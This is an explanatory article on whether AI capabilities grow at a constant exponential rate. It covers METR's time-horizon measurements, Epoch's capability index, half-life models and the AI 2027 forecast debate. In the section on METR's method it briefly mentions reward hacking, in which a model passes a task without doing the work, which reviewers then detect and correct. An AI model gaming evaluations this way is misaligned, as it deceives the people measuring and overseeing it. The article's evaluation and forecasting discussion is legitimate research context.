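# Whether AI capability and risk grow at a constant exponential rate across model generations

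## What a constant growth rate means and how AI progress is measured

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that each year, or each new generation of models, multiplies what AI systems can do by the same factor. Mathematicians call such growth exponential, or geometric when it happens in separate steps. Savings grow this way at a fixed rate of compound interest. Researchers disagree about whether a fixed multiplier describes AI progress, and about whether any such multiplier describes risk, meaning the likelihood and scale of the harm that AI systems could cause. The answer matters for planning because, if the rate is constant, a developer or a government can estimate from past data when models will reach a given level. If the rate is rising, models will reach that level sooner than estimated, and if it is falling, they will reach it later or never.

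Capability has several imperfect numerical measures, but risk has no agreed unit. If risk is expressed as a probability, it cannot exceed 100%, so it can grow by a constant multiplier only while it is small. For example, if the chance of some disaster started at 2% and tripled with every model generation, it would reach 6%, 18% and then 54%, and could not triple again.

### The curves

If a quantity grows at a constant rate per generation, its level after n generations is C(n) = C(0) × r^n, where C(0) is the starting level and r is the factor by which each generation multiplies it. With r = 3, the quantity grows 27-fold in three generations. In calendar time, the formula is C(t) = C(0) × 2^(t/D), where D is the time the quantity takes to double. A doubling time of six months gives a factor of 4 in one year and 16 in two. Growth is exponential as long as D stays constant, even if D is long,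 so a quantity that doubles every thirty years also grows exponentially.

Analysts usually plot exponential growth on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same amount (1, 10, 100, 1,000). AI progress needs such an axis because the measurements span a wide range. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take about 12 hours. The second figure is 1,440 times the first, so GPT-3.5 would be invisible on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis both fit, and exponential growth appears as a straight line that is steeper when the doubling time is shorter.

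The rival curves differ from the exponential in what happens to the doubling time.

| Curve | Formula for C(t) | Doubling time | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | C(0) + bt | Lengthens | Rises ever more gently |
| Exponential | C(0) × 2^(t/D) | Constant | Straight line |
| Sigmoid | K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Almost constant at first, then lengthens | Straight at first, then bends over to a flat ceiling at K |
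| Double exponential | e^(a + b·e^(ct)) | Shrinks, but never to zero | Bends upward |
| Hyperbolic | A / (T − t) | Shrinks to zero at date T | Bends upward and becomes vertical at T |

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling K, and it reaches half of K at date m. Far below the ceiling, it is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. Its growth rate has fallen by a tenth when it reaches a tenth of K and by half when it reaches half of K, after which the quantity can never double again. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that when analysts have only the left side of the curve to fit, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

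Growth is superexponential if its doubling time shrinks. A series that doubled in eight months, then seven, then six would qualify, as do the last two curves in the table. The hyperbolic curve is the extreme case. Its growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, and the level doubles every time half of the remaining time to date T has passed. Four years before T, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into the four years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, names AI systems that speed up AI research as a mechanism that could in principle produce this kind of growth. It adds that in finite systems, frictions usually lower the growth rate long before the curve would reach infinity at T, which turns the curve into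 an S. A hyperbola could therefore fit a stretch of history but is unlikely to fit all of it.

A series can also have a trend break, a date at which its level or slope changes, so that no single exponential curve fits both sides. On a logarithmic axis, a change of level looks like a step and a change of slope looks like a kink. Growth may be perfectly exponential both before and after a change of slope, but at different rates.

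The word "exponential" can mislead because its meaning depends on how the analyst transformed the data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola. It takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths before fitting the curves, so a "linear" trend in that analysis means exponential growth in task length, and an "exponential" one means double-exponential growth.

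### Per generation and per year

A constant growth factor per generation does not imply a constant growth factor per year, or the reverse, because the time between generations can change. The doubling time is the gap between generations divided by the number of doublings per generation. Suppose each generation can complete tasks four times as long as the last, which is two doublings. If generations are eight months apart, task length doubles every four months and grows 8-fold a year. If the gap falls to four months, task length doubles every two months and grows 64-fold a year, even though the factor per generation is still four. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would reach 16-hour tasks after sixteen months at the slower pace and 256-hour tasks at the faster one.

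Conversely, if the doubling time stays at four months while the gap between generations halves from eight months to four, the growth factor per generation drops from 4 to 2. Growth then slows when measured per generation, even though its rate over calendar time is unchanged.

Gaps between releases are irregular. In Epoch AI's list of models that set a new record on its capability index, GPT-5 (7 August 2025) is followed by GPT-5 Pro after 61 days, Gemini 3 Pro after another 42, GPT-5.2 Pro after 23, GPT-5.3 Codex after 56 and GPT-5.4 Pro after 28. These uneven gaps can distort a trend even when an analyst works in calendar time. If every release counts as one data point, busy periods get more weight than quiet ones, and Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases then automatically look like faster progress. As one check, Epoch AI draws a line between successive record-holders and reads off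 a value for every day.

### How a model is made, and what counts as a generation

That list also raises the question of whether GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 belong to different generations, which depends on how developers build a model. They start with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The result is called a base model. Developers then refine it by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and, increasingly, by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for successful outputs, making similar outputs more likely. RL works most easily on verifiable tasks, where a program can quickly check success, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct.

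Since 2024 developers have used RL heavily to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The boundary between these models and earlier ones is not perfectly clear. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers used more RL and let models use more computation on each answer, and the models began to produce reasoning text.

In the strict sense, a model generation is a new base model from a new large training run, together with the products built on it. Version numbers follow this definition only loosely. According to *The One-Word Census* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made V3-0324 by updating its existing V3 base model through later training. Its successor, V3.2, came from continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, also without a separate pretraining run. V3, V3-0324 and V3.2 are therefore one generation by the strict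 definition, though a reader of release announcements would count at least three.

OpenAI's model generations are similarly loosely defined, over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all the progress between them to later training and the shift to reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still distinguishes creating a base model from drawing out its abilities, but concedes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in algorithms can blur the phases. Anyone who claims a constant factor per generation therefore has to define a generation, because counting product names, base models or large jumps in pretraining would each give a different r for the same years.

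### Four measures of progress

Most of the argument about growth rates relies on four metrics, three that measure the outputs of training and one that measures its inputs.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR estimates it from a curve of success rates against task length. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon is not the time for which a model can work alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. For example, METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always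 failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone with little knowledge of the project, such as a new hire, and the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warned in May 2026 that its set of tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents an update that adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because time has a natural zero, it makes sense to say that a horizon has doubled.

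The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI, which produces the index, needs many benchmarks because a single one covers too narrow a range for long comparisons, with weak models all scoring near zero and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore assume that a model's score on a test equals σ(slope × (model capability − test difficulty)), where σ is a sigmoid, a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one two units above scores 88%. A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results at once.

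The data do not fix the zero or the unit of the ECI scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty, for example, leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale with two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). These scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, since other anchors would give a different percentage. Differences in points are meaningful but ratios are not, so constant progress on the ECI means gaining the same number of points each year. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score moves roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, which is why forecasters often treat steady gains in points as exponential growth. Whether either scale is the right one is disputed. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI.

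Pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts the next token in text held out of its training. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens, and a loss of zero would mean perfect prediction. No model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable, and OpenAI does not know the lowest achievable loss. OpenAI measures the loss on its own internal code, while other developers use different texts and tokenizers, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Pretraining loss also excludes any gains from later RL and reasoning.

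Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. A developer who uses twice as many operations, with a method that needs only a third as many for the same result, has six times the effective compute. Effective compute is an input, so its growth rate alone does not determine how capability grows. That also depends on how capability changes with effective compute, and Genewein and colleagues describe the two ends of the range. If each step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute as the step before, exponential growth in compute yields only linear growth in capability. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially with the same doubling time. Between these two cases, capability rises as a fractional power of effective compute.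 If it rises as the square root, it still grows exponentially but takes twice as long as compute to double.

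## The case for a constant growth rate

Those who expect AI to improve at a constant rate rely mainly on METR's time-horizon series. The series begins with OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, which could complete only tasks that take a programmer about two seconds. By late 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about a week. On a logarithmic axis, the points in between lie close to a straight line, even though rival companies built the models and changed their methods several times. Proponents therefore think forecasters should extend the line unless there is a specific reason to expect a bend.

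### From timed tasks to a trend line

To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish it as quickly as they can. One task Lee describes is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting its calculations for a graphics processor, which takes a person about eight hours. METR sets the length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow worker less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Failed attempts do not affect the length. According to a review of the original paper, *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong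 answer or running out of time after eight hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from its own quality checks.

The model then attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands and see the results. METR fixes any technical problems on a small practice set, then gives the model six independent runs at each task in the main set. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the work, and correct any affected scores.

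For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the H and k that best match the runs. If t equals H, the chance is 50% whatever the value of k. With H at 320 minutes and k at 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take 80 minutes and on 20% of tasks that take 21 hours. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which has grown at about the same rate as the 50% one.

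Finally, METR plots each model's horizon H on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fits the straight line log₂ H = a + t/D, where t is now calendar time and D is the doubling time. The line describes the frontier, so a model that was far behind the best models available at its release has little effect on it.

### The seven-month doubling time

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues applied this method to 170 tasks and to models released since 2019, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. The first and last models alone give nearly the same rate. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase in 72 months, or ten and a half doublings, one every 6.8 months.

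This calculation also shows why the doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were half or twice the measured one, the doubling time over the six years would become 7.6 or 6.3 months. Errors that affect every model equally matter even less. If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the slope of the line unchanged. In an outside reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves changed much more.

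An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend line. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its early-2026 set, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, they overstate both the ability of recent models and the recent growth rate.

METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse than an exponential. It rejected a sigmoid because it had seen no sign of slowing. In later work it found similar exponential trends outside its original domains, though the horizons differed considerably between domains. This is important for the constant-rate view because it suggests that regular growth is not peculiar to one set of programming tasks.

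### Later estimates of the rate

In January 2026 METR released a second version of the measurement, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old ones had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy shortcuts. The total rose from 170 to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR remeasured 14 of its 33 models. It kept the old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold, and combined them with the new ones to estimate a trend for the whole period.

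The table gives METR's doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR published them. The last two columns show one year of projected growth at the Time Horizon 1.1 rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year | 320 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6× | 19 hours |
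| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× | 92 hours |

The doubling time is shorter for later starting years on both sets of tasks. Two models give a rough check on the fastest figure. On the new tasks, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about five minutes and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 320 minutes. That is six doublings in 18 months, or one every three months.

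Part of the fall from 165 to 131 days comes from a change of tasks rather than faster progress. When METR switched to the new tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the old and new sets measure slightly different things.

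Kinniment and colleagues published the next version, with longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. Faisal wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, that the horizon of the best models was doubling about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker on tasks that need judgement.

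A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, multiplies the horizon by ten each year. It lies between the 89 and 131 days METR estimated in January for the recent past. Ten months of new models, many of them much stronger, had therefore not pushed the estimate below its earlier range. This is good evidence for a constant rate since about 2024, though it would be stronger if METR had used the same tasks both times.

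### One year of extrapolation

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, so the last column of the table gives three forecasts for late November 2026: 19, 37 and 92 hours. All three use the same constant growth rate and differ only in their starting point.

The forecast's starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours). At the middle growth rate, the bottom of that interval gives a horizon of 20 hours after a year and the top gives 84. Uncertainty about one model's horizon widens the forecast almost as much as the choice among the three rates does.

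The first test of these forecasts was Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At the three growth rates, the frontier time horizon would have reached about 7, 8 and 10 hours by then. METR measured roughly 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the result could not rule out any of the three rates.

The interval was so wide because METR had nearly run out of tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and the longest in the enlarged set took about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from fourteen and a half hours to eight or to twenty. (METR later corrected a curve-fitting error, which lowered the published estimate to about 12 hours.) Timing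 people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it.

The November update provides a better check. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 7.5 times that of Opus 4.5. The horizon therefore doubled 2.9 times in at most a year, or at least once every 125 days or so on average. The middle forecast of 37 hours came very close. The long-run doubling time of 196 days could have produced a 40-hour horizon only if Opus 4.5's true horizon had been near the top of its interval, at about twelve hours. "About a working week" is a loose figure from a different set of tasks, so the closeness of the match should not carry much weight. The forecast still succeeded over a period in which the horizon grew several-fold.

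### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, publicly tested this kind of reasoning on 14 January 2026 by predicting the longest time horizon METR would measure on its software tasks by the end of the year. The best model then was Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because the recent pace might have been faster, Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

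Weeks later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours, half the median, with ten months to go. Cotra did not take that number literally and looked at the individual tasks instead. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Outside the test, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) had written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that such agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

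The working week reported by November was about equal to the top of Cotra's original range and well below the revised guess. In April, Lee assumed one doubling every six or seven months and expected models to manage 40-hour tasks some time in 2027, but they did so in 2026. Cotra's first forecast and Lee's both used a rate close to the long-run average, and both were too low. A forecast based only on data since 2023 would have been more accurate.

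Cotra's revised guess gave more weight to what agents had actually built than to the trend line. Three doublings from 12 hours in February would bring the horizon to 96 hours. At 3.6 months each, they would take just under eleven months, so the horizon would reach 96 hours by the end of December. The guess of over 100 hours was therefore consistent with the faster rate, but only if the 12-hour estimate was right. That estimate could easily have been wrong, since its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

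### Why the rate might stay constant

A trend line is more convincing if there is a reason for it to be straight. The usual explanation is that developers have long multiplied the computation and data used in training by a roughly constant factor each year. If the horizon rises as a power of those inputs, it also grows exponentially, and it doubles faster than they do if the power is above 1.

That leaves the question of why the horizon should follow a power of the inputs at all. The philosopher Toby Ord offered part of an answer in 2025 with what he called a half-life for AI agents. In his account, an agent has the same chance of failing in each unit of a task's length, however long the task is. This is a constant hazard rate, the rule that describes radioactive decay. If H is the task length at which half of the attempts fail, the chance of success on a task of length t is

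S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 71% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes, and its 99% horizon less than one minute. Ord found that this curve, which has only one adjustable number for each model, fits METR's data reasonably well.

If the time horizon is treated as a half-life, it is inversely proportional to the hazard rate, the chance of failure for each hour of task length, as long as that rate is small. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes corresponds to a 12% chance of failure per hour. Three doublings later, at about 43 hours, the chance would be 1.6% per hour. Exponential growth in the horizon therefore means that the failure rate halves at regular intervals. This pattern is familiar in engineering, where each new version of a product often removes a similar share of the remaining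 faults.

Taken literally, the account conflicts with one of METR's results. If failures occurred at random during a task, a model would get mixed results on nearly every task close to its horizon. For a task with an even chance of success, six runs would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. But GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. The outcome seems to depend mostly on the task and much less on luck during the run.

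A different reading of the hazard rate avoids this problem. A long task is a series of smaller steps, each requiring some skill or knowledge, and the hazard rate is the share of steps that the model cannot do. If that share is 2%, a task with 34 steps has an even chance of containing at least one the model cannot do. If the share falls to 1%, a task needs 69 steps to have the same chance. A given task either contains such a step or doesn't, so repeated runs tend to end the same way. This reading also suggests how growing inputs lengthen the horizon. As a model trains on more examples and gets more practice, the share of steps it cannot do shrinks. If each doubling of relevant data and practice cuts that share by a constant fraction, then exponentially growing inputs produce an exponentially growing horizon. This relationship is a power law, and power laws are common in machine learning, but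 researchers have not shown that this one holds. It is an assumption that makes the two trends agree.

The explanation also assumes that longer tasks are harder because they contain more steps that must all go right. Cotra doubts that this remains true for very long tasks. Several people cannot usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on the last. But a month-long project can usually be divided into parts, and a year-long software project may be little more than a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. METR's definition already excludes the obvious cases by counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but real projects are harder to classify. If agents can divide them up, check each part and redo the parts that fail, errors no longer accumulate over the whole project, and the horizon in human working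 time could begin to grow faster than exponentially. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need, which would stay closer to the difficulty of the longest indivisible part.

### Whether a revised rate can be constant

The main objection to the constant-rate view comes from METR's own estimates, which put the doubling time at seven months in March 2025 and 3.6 months in November 2026. If it had stayed at seven months, the horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes to about seven hours by November 2026. The reported figure was about six times that. There is also a hint of the same problem in METR's longer series, where the straight line fitted slightly less well after METR joined the old readings to the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates.

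Defenders reply that growth is exponential in segments, with one rate until about 2024 and a faster one since. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though they had only six data points for that period. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, treats the January 2026 figures as confirmation. It also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. The argument is that a developer that uses 1% of its computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without much strain, but one that already uses half cannot. The change in growth rate would then come from a temporary surge in one input.

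This reply fits the account of growing inputs, in which the horizon grows at a steady rate only while the inputs do. The November estimate also gives it some support, since it shows no further shortening of the doubling time since January. The apparent break could also be partly an effect of the measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the best models made the easier move between 2023 and 2024.

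However, a constant-rate theory loses much of its usefulness if it allows breaks. The date of the 2024 break became clear only afterwards, and an analyst who may add a new segment whenever the old one fails can fit almost any curve. At least one company may already be in a third segment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's progress on its internal capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A long run of segments, each steeper than the last, would be hard to distinguish from faster-than-exponential growth.

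The choice of segment can shift a forecast by more than a year. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, models will get there around the middle of 2028. If it returns at once to its long-run average of 196 days, they will get there in late 2029.

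## The case for growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. One reason is that a long task may need few skills that a shorter one doesn't, so each doubling of length would require less progress than the one before. The other is that AI systems help to build their successors, so the same amount of progress would take less time.

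The horizon could grow faster than exponentially even if research never sped up, because long tasks might turn out to be easy extensions of medium ones. Steadily improving AI assistants could also help researchers reach each doubling sooner than the last, even if every doubling stayed equally hard.

### Why a second month might be easier than a second day

The best-known version of the argument about tasks comes from Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, which supplied the dates for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They suggested that, for people, the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks is smaller than the gap between one-day and two-day tasks. Someone who can complete a month-long project presumably already knows how to plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes, and a second month mostly requires more of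 the same. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure that this would apply to AI, since models had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

Error recovery is a more mechanical reason to expect growth faster than exponential. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake per hour. If it catches and repairs 90% of them, a fatal mistake occurs every 10 hours on average, and if it catches 99%, every 100 hours. If it caught them all, the length of the task would no longer matter. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies this reasoning to software jobs whose results are easy to check. Its author believes that doublings on such jobs have already begun to get easier, and estimates that the 50% horizon there is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he or she had expected a factor of about 4. That gap is good evidence that recovery matters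 where checking is easy, but much weaker evidence about work where mistakes stay hidden.

The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, doubts the premise even for people. titotal argues that an amateur with tutorials can often finish a week-long programming job, but a year-long one takes someone with years of experience. Moving from week-long to year-long jobs might be even harder for models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks.

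In a stronger form of the argument, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, reasons that if some future AI outperforms people at tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some date, which an exponential never does. A physicist who commented on the group's blog called such curves "unphysical" and replied that a superhuman system needs only a horizon longer than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime. METR also measures the horizon at a fixed success rate, and Lifland and Jurkovic conceded that people's success rates fall with task length too. An AI could therefore beat every human at every length and still have a finite horizon.

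### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

Suppose that the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time. The doublings then take 4 months, 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and so on, and although there are infinitely many of them, their sum is finite:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

In general, if the first doubling takes T and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the curve becomes infinite after T/α. Before then, the horizon is

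H(t) = H(0) / (1 − αt/T)^k, where k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α)

With α at 10%, k is about 6.6. With α at 50%, k is 1 and the curve is an ordinary hyperbola.

The curve stays close to an exponential at first. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, it reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in 18 months, compared with 23 months at a constant 4-month doubling time. The gap then widens quickly. With shrinking doubling times, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40, and twenty doublings, a million-fold increase, take 35 months. The formula has no meaning past month 40 because it raises a negative number to a fractional power, which does not give a real number.

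A curve that reaches infinite task length can't be literally correct, because it's unclear what a task of infinite length would be, and computers, electricity and researchers are all finite. Its defenders use it as an approximation over a limited period. They argue that once doubling times are short enough, a model crosses any high threshold soon after a lower one, so forecasters don't need to know exactly what time horizon full automation requires.

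However, the timing depends heavily on α. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the curve becomes infinite after 80 months when α is 5%, 40 months when α is 10%, and about 27 months when α is 15%.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its critics

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the first "superhuman coder" would appear. They defined it as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and that is efficient enough for 5% of the company's computers to run 30 copies per human engineer. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute time horizon at 80% reliability, and their middle estimate of the current doubling time was 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would shrink, 45% that it would stay constant and 10% that it would lengthen. Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%.

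Jurkovic's middle estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years. The table shows how long after March 2025 the forecast's central values reach each threshold, before its adjustments for cost, speed and help from AI. The last row adds a much higher threshold for comparison.

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
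|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,000 working years | 23 | October 2033 | August 2028 |

Raising the required time horizon from ten years to a thousand adds two and a half years to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, and four months if it shrinks. Lifland and Jurkovic also sped up every version of the forecast, including the "exponential" one, to allow for AI's help with research. Both got a median of 2027 from this method. Their broader judgements, which allowed for factors outside the simulation, were 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

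titotal, a computational physicist, went through the code and objected first to the curve itself. Because the date of infinity depends only on T and α, the starting horizon drops out. A model that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. Such a curve needs strong support, titotal argued, yet the simulation fixed α at 10% in every run, with no allowance for uncertainty. A graph that the group had circulated as its prediction gave the figure as 15%, and Lifland confirmed that the simulation had not produced the graph, which was meant only to give a rough idea.

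The historical evidence was also thin. Lifland and Jurkovic pointed to METR's shorter doubling time since 2024, but titotal replied that this could be a move to a faster exponential or a one-off gain. Lifland and Jurkovic had also noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. A shrinking delay makes progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it was, which weakens the case for acceleration. Lifland agreed to remove the point.

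titotal applied the forecast's research speed-up to earlier years and found it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. titotal then fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's data. The curves fit the past data almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

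The AI Futures Project disputed most of these criticisms but acknowledged some outright errors. One was in the code that modelled how much AI speeds up research. Halfway between speeds of 1.1 and 8.5, the program used 3.06 instead of 1.87, which moved the median by about nine months. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that all the corrections together pushed Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The group still defended the exercise, arguing that intuition combined with a simulation is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of publishing a forecast, but a correction of more than two years shows that the original dates deserved little confidence.

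Later data fit the forecast's curve better than its dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025. If the forecast's central values apply to that horizon, shrinking doubling times would have raised it to about 52 hours by November 2026, and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months would have raised it to about 21 hours. The reported figure, roughly a working week, lies between the two. But a constant doubling time of 3.8 months would also have produced it, so it is not evidence that growth is faster than exponential.

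### Horizons measured against people

A model's time horizon at a fixed success rate may never become infinite, which suggests measuring models against people instead. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post about large language models (LLMs), proposes defining the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. On METR's fitted curves, GPT-5 was more reliable than those people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours.

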